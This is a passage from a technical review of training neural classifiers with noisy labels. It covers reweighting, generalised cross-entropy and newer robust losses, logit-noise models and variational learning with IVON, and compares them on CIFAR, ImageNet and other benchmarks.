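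Overfitting causes a second problem, because if the network fits every label exactly, all losses are zero and all weights are equal. Karakulev and colleagues therefore monitor accuracy on a held-out set with noisy labels. Once it drops, they set the lowest weights to zero, with a threshold that should let through at most 5% of the bad examples. On CIFAR-10 with pair-flip noise, leaving out this step lowered test accuracy.

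The results are strong with the extra step. The table below gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 45% wrong labels. The asymmetric noise depends on the true class. The competing methods include some that train two networks together and others that filter examples by loss or uncertainty.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, best rival | CIFAR-10, RLVI | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, best rival | CIFAR-100, RLVI |
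|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 60.2 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 42.4 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Asymmetric | 75.0 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 39.9 | 39.5 | 55.8 |
| Pair-flip | 52.3 | 72.5 | 89.1 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 55.8 |
| Instance-dependent | 55.5 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 43.2 | 52.5 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain is largest for pair-flip noise. RLVI did not need the true noise rate, which most of the competing methods used. It was also fast, taking 10.5 seconds per pass through CIFAR-100, compared with 8.8 for standard training and about 18 for the methods with two networks. It is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from the inferred weights and how much from discarding examples at the right moment.

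### Generalised cross-entropy

Classification has its own line of robust losses, which grew out of a property of mean absolute error (MAE). For a classifier, MAE is 1 − p up to a constant factor. Added up over all K possible labels, it always comes to K − 1, whatever the model predicts. Under symmetric noise with rate η, the expected loss is therefore

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (loss on the true label) + constant

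With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor is 0.56. Multiplying a loss by a positive number does not change which model minimizes it, so the best model for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. For K classes, this holds at any noise rate below (K − 1)/K.

The guarantee concerns the minimum, and training with MAE may never get near it. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. MAE reached at most 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

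L = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

As q approaches 0, GCE becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is MAE. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is −p^(q−1)∇p. The gradient of cross-entropy is −∇p/p, so GCE multiplies it by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example whose label has probability 0.1 gets a multiplier of 0.20, and one whose label has probability 0.9 gets 0.93.

GCE also fits the duality. If f is the cross-entropy, then p^q is exp(−qf), which is the slope of the curve (1 − exp(−qf))/q. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a truncated version that ignores every example with p below 0.5, and trained it by alternating between updating the model and setting each example's weight to 0 or 1. They noted that few examples pass this cutoff early in training.

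The multiplier p^q depends on the given label, while an inverse-variance weight depends only on the photograph. The four photographs from the first section show the difference. "Pull" here means how strongly the loss pushes the given label's score above the other scores. It is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p^q(1 − p) for GCE.

| Photograph | Given label | p | Inverse-variance weight | Cross-entropy pull | GCE multiplier | GCE pull |
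|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car | car | 0.95 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Clear car | ambulance (wrong) | 0.05 | 21 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Blurred vehicle | car | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Unusual ambulance | ambulance | 0.30 | 4.8 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The wrong label supplies 43% of the total pull under cross-entropy. Inverse-variance weights raise its share to 76%, and GCE lowers it to 15%. At q = 1, where GCE becomes MAE, the pull is p(1 − p), which for two classes equals the predictive variance. MAE therefore pulls hardest where inverse-variance weighting gives the least weight.

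Like the other label-dependent weights, GCE changes the prediction an ideal model would make. If 70% of a photograph's labels are "ambulance", GCE with q = 0.7 moves the prediction from 0.70 to 0.94.

### Why robust losses learn slowly

GCE reduces the unusual ambulance's influence on training by more than half, even though its label is correct. At the start of training, GCE downweights every example in this way.

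Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, trace the slow learning to these initial weights. An untrained classifier gives each of K classes a probability of roughly 1/K. With 10 classes, the initial weight is about 0.90 for cross-entropy, 0.18 for GCE and 0.09 for MAE. With 100 classes, it is 0.99, 0.04 and 0.01. Under MAE, the network's predictions for the examples then barely change before the learning rate decays. Zhang and Sabuncu instead argued that MAE treats all examples equally and so neglects the difficult ones. Ou and Zhang's account fits better with the fact that MAE works on ten classes. With clean labels, MAE reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, close to the 93.0% of cross-entropy, but only 9.9% on CIFAR-100, against 71.0%. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training set was only 10.3%, so the network failed to learn rather than overfitting.

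When Ou and Zhang adapted the weights to the number of classes, losses that had failed badly became competitive. They also found that changing the learning-rate schedule could make robust losses vulnerable to noise, or make cross-entropy look robust. Comparing two losses under one schedule therefore gives weak evidence about the losses themselves.

Published estimates of how much accuracy GCE loses on clean labels vary. On CIFAR-100, Ou and Zhang measured a drop of 0.9 points relative to cross-entropy. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, found no drop when they chose the equivalent of q by validation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, measured a drop of 6.9 points. The choice of q probably explains part of the spread.

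### Losses since generalised cross-entropy

An older alternative, symmetric cross-entropy, adds an MAE-like term to ordinary cross-entropy. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) points out that GCE replaces cross-entropy, while the symmetric version keeps it as a separate term. A label with very low probability therefore still has a substantial influence on training, which helps the model learn hard examples but also memorise wrong labels. In tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, symmetric cross-entropy beat GCE by 70.4% to 64.1% on clean CIFAR-100, but lost by 40.0% to 58.0% with 40% symmetric noise.

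GCE is hard to optimise because it is not convex in the class scores, so its slope can be nearly flat far from the minimum. Bondugula and colleagues make the problem convex in the scores by replacing the usual conversion from scores to probabilities with one matched to the loss. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from GCE's 51.4% to 52.7%, compared with 42.3% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 the new version was slightly worse than GCE. Calibration improved more clearly, with the error on CIFAR-100 falling from 37% to 24%, although cross-entropy's error was only 6%.

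Wang, Zhou and colleagues define a loss's variation ratio as its steepest slope with respect to p divided by its shallowest. The ratio is 1 for MAE and infinite for cross-entropy and for GCE with q below 1. They prove that a loss tolerates noise if this ratio is no larger than the frequency of the right label divided by that of the most common wrong label. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the limit is 0.2/0.089, or 2.25. With 45% pair-flip noise, it is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22.

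Their simplest loss, −log(p + a), has a variation ratio of (1 + a)/a. It multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p/(p + a), which is the weight from the latent Bernoulli model with a fixed ε. A model of corrupted examples and a bound on slopes therefore lead to the same loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a = 5 in a CIFAR-10 demonstration, which corresponds to assuming in the latent model that 83% of examples are bad. This value gives a variation ratio of 1.2, just low enough for the pair-flip case.

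For most benchmarks they add normalised cross-entropy, which divides the cross-entropy by its sum over all possible labels. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy in percent at the end of training. The human labels come from CIFAR-100N, and the third row shows the earlier loss that performed best under noise.

| Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | 40% instance-dependent | Human labels |
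|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.0 | 38.0 | 8.0 | 41.5 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| GCE | 64.1 | 58.0 | 19.8 | 41.9 | 56.8 | 50.1 |
| Best earlier combination | 70.3 | 61.7 | 28.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| −log(p + a), combined | 72.5 | 64.8 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 57.4 |

The new loss no longer lowers accuracy on clean labels, and it improves on GCE in every column. Its smallest margin over the best earlier combination is one percentage point, on human labels. Results on datasets collected from the web are mixed. On WebVision, a set of images from web searches, the new loss alone scored 69.7%, against 61.2% for cross-entropy and 59.4% for GCE. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs, the same three losses scored 70.0%, 68.1% and 68.9%, a gain of about one point over GCE after seven years of work on robust losses.

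A robust loss can also replace cross-entropy inside a larger method. DivideMix treats examples with suspect labels as unlabelled and trains on the network's own guesses for them. Replacing its cross-entropy with −log(p + a) raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.7% on the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10. The best robust loss without DivideMix reached 81.4% on the same labels. The networks and training settings differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reweighting alone misses much of the possible improvement.

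Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, build losses from simple one-variable functions and report results that match or beat those of earlier losses. They also show that existing robust losses can still overfit. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of GCE rose quickly and then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise. The multiplier p^q probably explains this. A wrong label has little pull only while its probability is low. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.3, the label's pull under GCE with q = 0.7 grows from 0.04 to 0.30.

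## Noise on the logits in classification

A regression network can predict an age of 40 with a variance of 1 or of 100, but a classifier's predicted probabilities determine the variance of the label. If it gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.7, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and cross-entropy has no separate variance that the network can raise when a label looks wrong. Kendall and Gal call classifiers with input-dependent noise "peculiar models" because every classifier's uncertainty already varies with the input.

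Their solution puts the noise on the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts to probabilities. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each class's logit. Computing the loss for an example then takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with the predicted variances to the mean logits.
2. Convert the noisy logits to probabilities and record the probability of the given label.
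3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh noise and average the recorded probabilities.
4. Take the negative logarithm of the average.

Sampling is necessary because the exact average has no known formula. It adds little computation, since the network runs once and only the final conversion of logits to probabilities repeats.

Taking the logarithm after averaging lets noise weaken a label's influence. Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour (2023), in *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise*, derive the gradient and show that it weights each draw in proportion to the probability that draw gives the label. Suppose two draws give the label probabilities of 0.02 and 0.50. Their plain average is 0.26, and a noiseless classifier that predicted this probability would have a pull of 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 towards the label. With noise, the second draw gets most of the weight, so the weighted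 average is 0.48 and the pull is only 0.52.

### The two-class case

With two classes, a single logit f is enough, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−f)) converts it to the probability of "ambulance". If f has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately

E[sigmoid(f)] ≈ sigmoid(km), with k = 1/√(1 + πv/8)

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, extend this classical approximation to many classes. They give each class its own sigmoid and divide each output by the total, which removes the need for sampling. They also prove that the error due to the sigmoid approximation does not grow with the number of classes.

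For the label "ambulance", the loss is −log sigmoid(km), and its derivative with respect to m is −k(1 − sigmoid(km)). The factor k weights the example and depends only on the photograph, while the factor in brackets also depends on the label. The table gives the size of the derivative for a network that favours "car" (m = −2) and one that favours "ambulance" (m = +2).

| Variance v | k | Pull at m = −2 | Pull at m = +2 |
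|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

A variance of 4 nearly halves the pull of a label that contradicts the prediction and slightly increases the pull of one that agrees. The increase occurs because the averaged prediction becomes less confident (0.78 instead of 0.88), which outweighs the smaller k. As v grows further, both pulls shrink toward zero, approximately as 0.8/√v. A hundredfold increase in variance then cuts the pull by a factor of about 10, compared with 100 under the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which divides by v itself.

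Training raises the variance v when the mean logit m is on the wrong side of zero for the label, and lowers it otherwise. For a mislabelled photograph with m = −2, the loss is 2.13 without noise, 1.50 at v = 4, and approaches 0.69 as v grows. In regression, the ½ log v term in the loss stops such growth. The classification loss has no such term, so only similar photographs with correct labels limit v.

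Luo, Gooya and Ho (2025) warn in *UDF-GMA* that early in training, when most predictions are poor, a network can raise the variance v and ignore the data. They trained a network to recognise abnormal movements in preterm infants and added a penalty of exp(v) − 1 to the loss. Accuracy on infants outside the training set rose from 65.3% to 69.7%. Better down-weighting is unlikely to explain the gain, because a small increase in v can lower the sampled loss by at most half that increase, while the penalty rises by at least the full increase. The combined loss is therefore always lowest at v = 0, so the penalty seems to have switched the noise off.

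Logit noise also leaves the ideal prediction unchanged. If labellers call a photograph "ambulance" 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the probability averaged over the noise is 0.7. The network can produce this with a mean logit of m = 0.85 and no noise, or with m = 1.36 and a noise variance of v = 4, and collecting more labels for that photograph would not distinguish the two. The same holds with more classes, because a softmax without noise can produce any set of probabilities. Any benefit must therefore come from how the network learns and generalises from limited data.

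### Temperature

Kendall and Gal's own gains in segmentation were small. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) attributed this partly to a setting that the original method left at its default.

The method starts from a model of choice used in econometrics, in which every class has a score equal to a predicted mean plus noise, and the label is the class with the highest score. If the noise follows the same Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) for every class and input, the label probabilities are exactly those of the softmax. Ordinary training is therefore equivalent to assuming noise of a fixed size on the logits.

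Gaussian noise with predicted variances removes that restriction, but picking the highest score gives no usable gradient. Collier and colleagues approximate the choice with a softmax of the scores divided by a temperature τ. If two classes score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.999 at τ = 0.15. A lower temperature approximates the choice more closely but makes the sampled gradients more variable. Kendall and Gal's loss is the case τ = 1.

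In the two-class approximation, the averaged probability becomes sigmoid(m/√(τ² + πv/8)). The temperature adds a constant to the noise term, much like the ε that Mai and colleagues added to their variances, and limits how much the weights can differ. A photograph with v = 0 gets 1.6 times the weight of one with v = 4 at τ = 1, and 8.4 times the weight at τ = 0.15. In principle the network can cancel any temperature by rescaling its predicted means and noise, so the temperature mainly affects how training proceeds.

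The first tests in the 2020 paper used CIFAR-10 with clean labels for four classes and error rates from 10% to 60% for the other six. With the best temperature τ, accuracy on clean test labels was 85.9%, compared with 85.3% at τ = 1 and 85.1% to 85.8% for three methods designed for noisy labels. The calibration error was 4 percentage points, compared with 8 to 22 for those three methods. But the test labels used to measure calibration contained the same errors as the training labels, so a model that confidently recovered the true labels would have looked badly calibrated.

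On ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million images in 21,843 classes, adding predicted noise to the logits raised accuracy from 45.9% to 46.8% when the temperature τ was tuned, but did not raise it at τ = 1. Tuning the temperature of an ordinary network gave 46.3%, so nearly half of the gain did not require predicted noise. On the segmentation benchmarks Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, the noise method with a tuned temperature raised test-set overlap by 0.7 and 0.6 points, but at τ = 1 it did slightly worse than ordinary training on both.

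### Correlated noise

Labellers may mistake one dog breed for another, but they rarely mistake a dog for an elephant. To account for this pattern, Collier, Mustafa and colleagues extended the model so that the noise on different logits could be correlated, in their 2021 paper *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*.

Correlation matters because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If two logits each have variance v and their covariance is c, their difference has variance 2v − 2c. Suppose one breed's mean logit is 2 higher than another's and both logits have variance 4. Considering only these two breeds, the leader's average probability is 0.73 if the noise is independent. It rises to 0.82 if the covariance is 3, because the logits mostly move together, and falls to 0.69 if the covariance is −3. A positive covariance also lets both breeds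 become more or less likely relative to every other class without changing their odds relative to each other.

With 1,000 classes, the covariance matrix for each image has 500,500 distinct entries. The 2021 method builds the noise from 15 random numbers shared by all classes, plus one independent random number per class. The network predicts how sensitive each class is to each shared number, and in total it predicts 16,000 values for an image's noise. For the largest datasets, a version that predicts fewer values uses the same sensitivities for all images and only rescales them for each image.

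The results below come from that paper. The first three rows show accuracy in percent, and the last two show average precision, a measure for images with several labels. JFT is a Google collection of 300 million images, and an estimated 20% of its labels are wrong.

| Training and test data | Ordinary training | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
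| WebVision | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| WebVision, tested on ImageNet | 67.0 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| ImageNet-21k | 45.9 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| JFT | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

The WebVision score was a record at the time, but the method gained only 0.5 points there, compared with 2.6 points on ImageNet. WebVision's labels come from text found near images on the web, and ImageNet's come from human annotators. If the method worked mainly by suppressing wrong labels, it would probably have helped more on WebVision, although the two experiments used different networks.

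There is some evidence that noise reduces memorisation. Tripling the length of training on ImageNet added 0.2 points without noise, 0.4 with independent noise and 0.8 with correlated noise. Features learned with correlated noise also transferred better. After pre-training on JFT and fine-tuning on 19 small datasets, average accuracy was 71.3% with correlated noise and 70.5% without noise.

### Regression on the logits

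Englesson and colleagues turn classification into regression to get the exact weighting of the regression loss. They convert each label into a target logit. Full certainty would require an infinite logit, so they first soften every label by 1%. With two classes, "ambulance" then becomes a probability of 0.995, or a logit of 5.29, and "car" becomes −5.29. The network predicts a mean and a variance for the target and trains with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The assumed noise follows a logistic-normal distribution when converted back to probabilities, which gives the method its name. After training, users discard the variance and classify with the mean.

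An error of r pulls on the mean with strength r/v, where v is the predicted variance. If the predicted variance matched the squared error, the strength would be 1/r. For a network with a mean logit of −2, the label "ambulance" would then pull with strength 0.14 and the label "car" with 0.30, so the label that contradicts the prediction would pull less. A constant sets a minimum variance, which keeps the pull from becoming very large when the error is tiny.

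This loss changes the ideal prediction. If 70% of a photograph's labels are "ambulance", the average target logit is 0.4 × 5.29 = 2.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89. This higher probability is an improvement if the other 30% of labels are mistakes, but it is overconfident if the photograph is ambiguous.

The network still predicts the variance from the photograph alone, so it must recognise which photographs have wrong labels. Englesson and colleagues expect this to work when errors follow a pattern, as when labellers confuse cats with dogs. Symmetric errors have no pattern, so the network can only memorise them.

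Their experiments fit this account. They reimplemented every method in the same code, chose settings on noisy validation labels and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of training. The symmetric and pair-flip columns have 40% label noise, the CIFAR-10N column uses its noisiest set of human labels, and GCE is the generalised cross-entropy from the previous section.

| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, pair-flip | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | Clothing1M |
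|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.6 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 71.0 |
| Sampled noise, τ = 1 | 58.5 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 58.9 | 42.9 | 70.9 |
| Sampled noise, tuned τ | 63.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 62.0 | 45.8 | 72.2 |
| Correlated noise | 62.9 | 41.5 | 45.8 | 63.3 | 45.6 | 72.4 |
| GCE | 84.7 | 54.0 | 36.8 | 77.5 | 48.8 | 72.0 |
| Logistic-normal | 81.4 | 55.6 | 61.2 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 72.0 |

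With pair-flip noise on CIFAR-100, the logistic-normal method loses less than 4 points from its clean accuracy of 64.9% and beats every alternative by at least 15 points. GCE does better than the logistic-normal method on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise and on the CIFAR-10N labels. Kendall and Gal's original loss is indistinguishable from cross-entropy on all three datasets with natural errors. Its tuned and correlated versions improve accuracy on those datasets, but by less than 5 points on CIFAR-10N, where GCE improves it by 18. Englesson and colleagues also tracked training accuracy on the mislabelled images and found that the correlated-noise network eventually fitted many of the wrong labels, while their logistic-normal network fitted far fewer.

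More recent results on human labels don't settle the ranking. Hu and Ma report 61.8% for cross-entropy and 75.3% for GCE on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, which is close to the figures above. But on CIFAR-100N their cross-entropy baseline is 49.7%, almost as high as the logistic-normal score in the table. A change of network and training settings can therefore raise accuracy as much as a change of loss. Comparing gains over each paper's own baseline is fairer. The logistic-normal method gained 7.6 points on CIFAR-100N, and the combined robust loss of Wang, Zhou and colleagues gained 8.1.

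Zero-mean noise is also a doubtful model of class errors, which always move the label towards some other class. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Classification via Regression for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Englesson and Azizpour (2024) use a shifted Gaussian noise model that combines reweighting with label correction, and report strong results on several noisy datasets.

### Down-weighting or confusion between classes

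A single variance per example can only reduce the influence of the whole label, whereas a covariance over the logits can reduce the influence of part of it. Suppose a photograph is labeled "dog" but the network assigns substantial probability to "cat". High variance in the difference between the cat and dog logits weakens the training signal for choosing "dog" over "cat", while the label still trains the network to rule out "ship".

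Englesson and colleagues tested the difference by training the logit regression with increasingly flexible covariances. The first row is cross-entropy, for comparison.

| Noise model | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 59.0 | 42.8 |
| Same fixed variance for all examples | 65.6 | 47.7 |
| One variance per example | 71.1 | 46.4 |
| One variance per class and example | 69.9 | 47.0 |
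| Covariance between classes | 74.3 | 50.4 |

The fixed variance gives every example the same weight, so the first gain, of 6.6 and 4.9 points, comes only from using squared error on the logits. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10N, using one variance per example adds another 5.5 points, and using the covariance adds a further 3.2. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100N, one variance per example lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, which is within the spread between runs, and the covariance then adds 3.9. Down-weighting alone therefore helps on CIFAR-10N, but there is no evidence that it helps on CIFAR-100N, while using the covariance to model the direction of the errors helps on both datasets.

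The covariances learned from ImageNet also reflect real confusions. Among nearly a million class pairs, the ten whose average covariance is furthest from zero include partridge and ruffed grouse (−0.46), two kinds of schnauzer (0.27), and tennis ball and racket (−0.26). Collier and colleagues looked at 3,565 validation images that the correlated model classified correctly and an ordinary network did not. The ordinary network's wrong answer tended to be a class whose covariance with the right one was strongly positive or negative. This shows that the model learned which classes resemble each other or appear together. It is weaker evidence that the covariances caused the improvement, because an ordinary network's errors cluster on the same pairs.

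Other ImageNet runs suggest that down-weighting accounts for less than half of the 2.6-point gain. Extra parameters explain little of it, since an ordinary network of the same size reached 77.1%. Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, without any noise, gave 78.2%. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label, and separate sigmoids may suit them better.

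The correlated model reached 79.3% with 10,000 noise draws per example. With one draw, there is nothing to average before taking the logarithm, so a noisy example no longer loses influence in the same way. In the two-class case with v = 4 and m = −2, the expected pull would be 0.78 instead of 0.48, and it would approach 0.5 instead of zero as v grew. But the model with one draw still reached 78.5%, 1.8 points above ordinary training.

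## Variational learning over model parameters

A network with noise on its logits learns how much noise to add for each photograph. Variational learning also makes the logits noisy, but the noise comes from uncertainty about the model's parameters. Training finds a probability distribution over the parameters, and different draws from it give different logits for the same photograph. Every example keeps a weight of 1 in the loss, unlike in the latent-weight methods, so any change in an example's influence comes from the spread of this distribution.

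### The variational objective

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, write the objective as

L(q) = λ E_q[average training loss] + KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the distribution that training adjusts, p is a prior distribution chosen in advance, and E_q is an average over draws from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they differ more. The scale λ is usually the number of training examples, which makes the first term the total expected loss.

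In practice q is usually a Gaussian with a separate mean m and standard deviation σ for each parameter, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. The divergence then penalises large means, just as ordinary weight decay does. It also keeps σ from shrinking to zero. Suppose the average loss is a parabola with curvature h in some parameter. A spread of σ adds ½λhσ² to the first term, while the divergence contributes ½λδσ² − log σ, where 1/(λδ) is the prior's variance. The sum is lowest at

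σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ))

A parameter that is closely determined by the data has high curvature and therefore a small spread. More data also reduce the spread, because λ grows with the number of examples. The resulting variance in the logits is therefore epistemic, whereas Kendall and Gal's logit noise was meant to be aleatoric.

The parameter λ, which several papers call the "effective sample size", controls the amount of parameter noise and is unrelated to Kish's formula. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) warns that a small λ can make training unstable. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) lowers λ because noisier parameters make a model try more varied answers during reinforcement learning.

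### The IVON optimiser

Early variational methods applied ordinary gradient descent to m and σ, and struggled even on moderately sized networks. A later method worked on ImageNet but needed the squared gradient of every single example, which roughly doubled the cost. Shen and colleagues' optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), costs about as much as the standard optimiser Adam. Each step goes as follows:

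1. Draw parameters θ from the Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the batch loss at θ.
3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
4. Update the running averages g of the gradient and h of the curvature.
5. Change the mean by −α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate.
6. Set σ to 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The estimate in step 3 works because the gradient changes faster with θ where the loss is more curved. For a parabola, the gradient at θ is the gradient at m plus h(θ − m). Multiplying by (θ − m)/σ² and averaging over draws gives exactly h. But a single draw can give a negative estimate, and enough of those would make the variance in step 6 negative. IVON prevents this by adding ½(1 − β)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ) to the running average, where β is the share of the old average it keeps. With this term, h + δ can lose at most half its value in one step, so it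 stays positive.

On ImageNet, a 50-layer network trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy when predictions were averaged over 64 draws of the parameters, compared with 76.6% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 75.2% for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Its calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, against 3.8 for SGD and 6.6 for AdamW. Using only the mean parameters gave 77.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 3.5 points, so the averaging mostly improved calibration. IVON also trained language models with up to 773 million parameters and predicted held-out text slightly better than AdamW. Shen and colleagues report that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common type of layer, and that too low a starting value for h can destabilise training.

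### Why the expected loss shifts the labels

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, worked out what the expected loss does to noisy labels. Their exact result is for logistic regression, where the logit is f = φ·θ for an input with features φ. With a label y of 0 or 1, the loss is log(1 + exp(f)) − yf, and its gradient is

φ × (sigmoid(f) − y)

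Variational learning averages this gradient over draws of θ. The features φ are the same for every draw, so only the sigmoid changes:

φ × (E[sigmoid(f)] − y)

Let f̄ be the logit at the mean parameters. Adding and subtracting sigmoid(f̄) gives

φ × (sigmoid(f̄) − (y + ε)), with ε = sigmoid(f̄) − E[sigmoid(f)]

This is the gradient of ordinary training at the mean parameters, with the label moved from y to y + ε. The prior still adds weight decay. Yang and colleagues prove the result for a fixed spread, then extend it to a Newton-style method that learns the spread. That method shifts the labels in the same way and averages the curvature over draws too.

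A photograph labelled "ambulance" (y = 1) might have a logit with mean −2 and variance 4. The sigmoid of the mean is 0.12, and the averaged-sigmoid approximation gives an expected sigmoid of 0.22. The shift is the difference, −0.10, so the label becomes 0.90 and the error falls from 0.88 to 0.78. If the mean is +2 instead, the sigmoid of the mean is 0.88 and the expected sigmoid is 0.78, so the label becomes 1.10 and the error rises from 0.12 to 0.22. The shift therefore reduces the influence of labels that contradict the prediction and increases the influence of those that agree with it.

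Label smoothing, a standard technique, also moves labels, but moves them all towards equal probabilities. With two classes and a smoothing rate of 0.2, a label of 1 always becomes 0.9. The table compares the pull of an "ambulance" label under the different methods.

| Training method | Logit variance | Pull at mean −2 | Pull at mean +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Label smoothing, rate 0.2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
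| Expected loss | 4 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Expected loss | 100 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Logarithm of averaged probability | 4 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Logarithm of averaged probability | 100 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Label smoothing and the expected loss weaken the contradicting label equally, but label smoothing also removes almost all of the agreeing label's influence. The name "adaptive label smoothing" is a little misleading, because a label of 1.10 is the opposite of a smoothed label.

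The last two rows use the loss from the previous section, which averages the probability before taking the logarithm. Its pull is roughly the expected-loss pull multiplied by the factor k from that section, which shrinks towards zero as the variance grows, so the example loses its influence. The expected loss has no such factor. Under it, the pulls of the labels "ambulance" and "car" for any photograph add up to 1 whatever the variance, so uncertainty moves influence from contradicting labels to agreeing ones without changing the total. Variational learning therefore does not give uncertain inputs less weight the way inverse-variance weighting does.

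Training also cannot reduce the expected loss on a mislabeled example by raising the variance. For the photograph with mean logit −2, a variance of 4 lowers the loss on the averaged probability from 2.13 to 1.50, but raises the expected loss to about 2.35. The variance comes instead from the prior and the amount of data.

### How strong the shift can be

The direct effect on a wrong label is modest. If all four photographs in the earlier tables have a logit variance of 4, the mislabelled clear car's pull falls from 0.95 to 0.86, and its share of the total pull falls from 43% to 41%. Generalised cross-entropy reduced that share to 15%, but it also reduced the unusual ambulance's pull from 0.70 to 0.30, whereas a variance of 4 reduces it only to 0.63.

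Most of the benefit must come from correct labels on similar photographs. Suppose there are 20 nearly identical clear cars, one of them labelled "ambulance", and the model gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.05. In ordinary training, the 19 correct labels pull with a total strength of 0.95, the wrong label pulls equally hard in the other direction, and learning stops. With a logit variance of 4, the correct labels pull with a total strength of 2.6, against 0.86 for the wrong one. If the variance stays at 4, learning stops only when the mean parameters give "ambulance" a probability of about 0.01. The probability averaged over parameter draws is still 0.05, which matches the label frequency of 1 in 20.

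A model with few parameters and plenty of data hardly benefits from reweighting, because the data leave little uncertainty about the parameters. In logistic regression, each example's logit variance can be multiplied by the average slope of its sigmoid. Once training has converged, the mean of these products over all examples cannot exceed the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.01. For a prediction near one half, that corresponds to a logit variance of about 0.04, which shifts labels by less than 0.002. For a large network with hundreds of parameters per training image, the limit is too high to matter.

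For neural networks, the result is only approximate, because the features also change with each draw. Yang and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line around the mean logit, so the label shift becomes the slope of the sigmoid times the spread of the logit times a random number with mean zero. This describes how much a label varies from one step to the next, but that variation averages out. The approximation misses the lasting shift in the example above, which comes from the sigmoid's curvature.

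The jitter does at least distinguish unusual examples from typical ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that IVON gave more label noise to unclear digits than to typical ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its softened labels resembled those of online label smoothing, an existing method that derives softened labels from the model's own predictions.

### Tests with wrong labels

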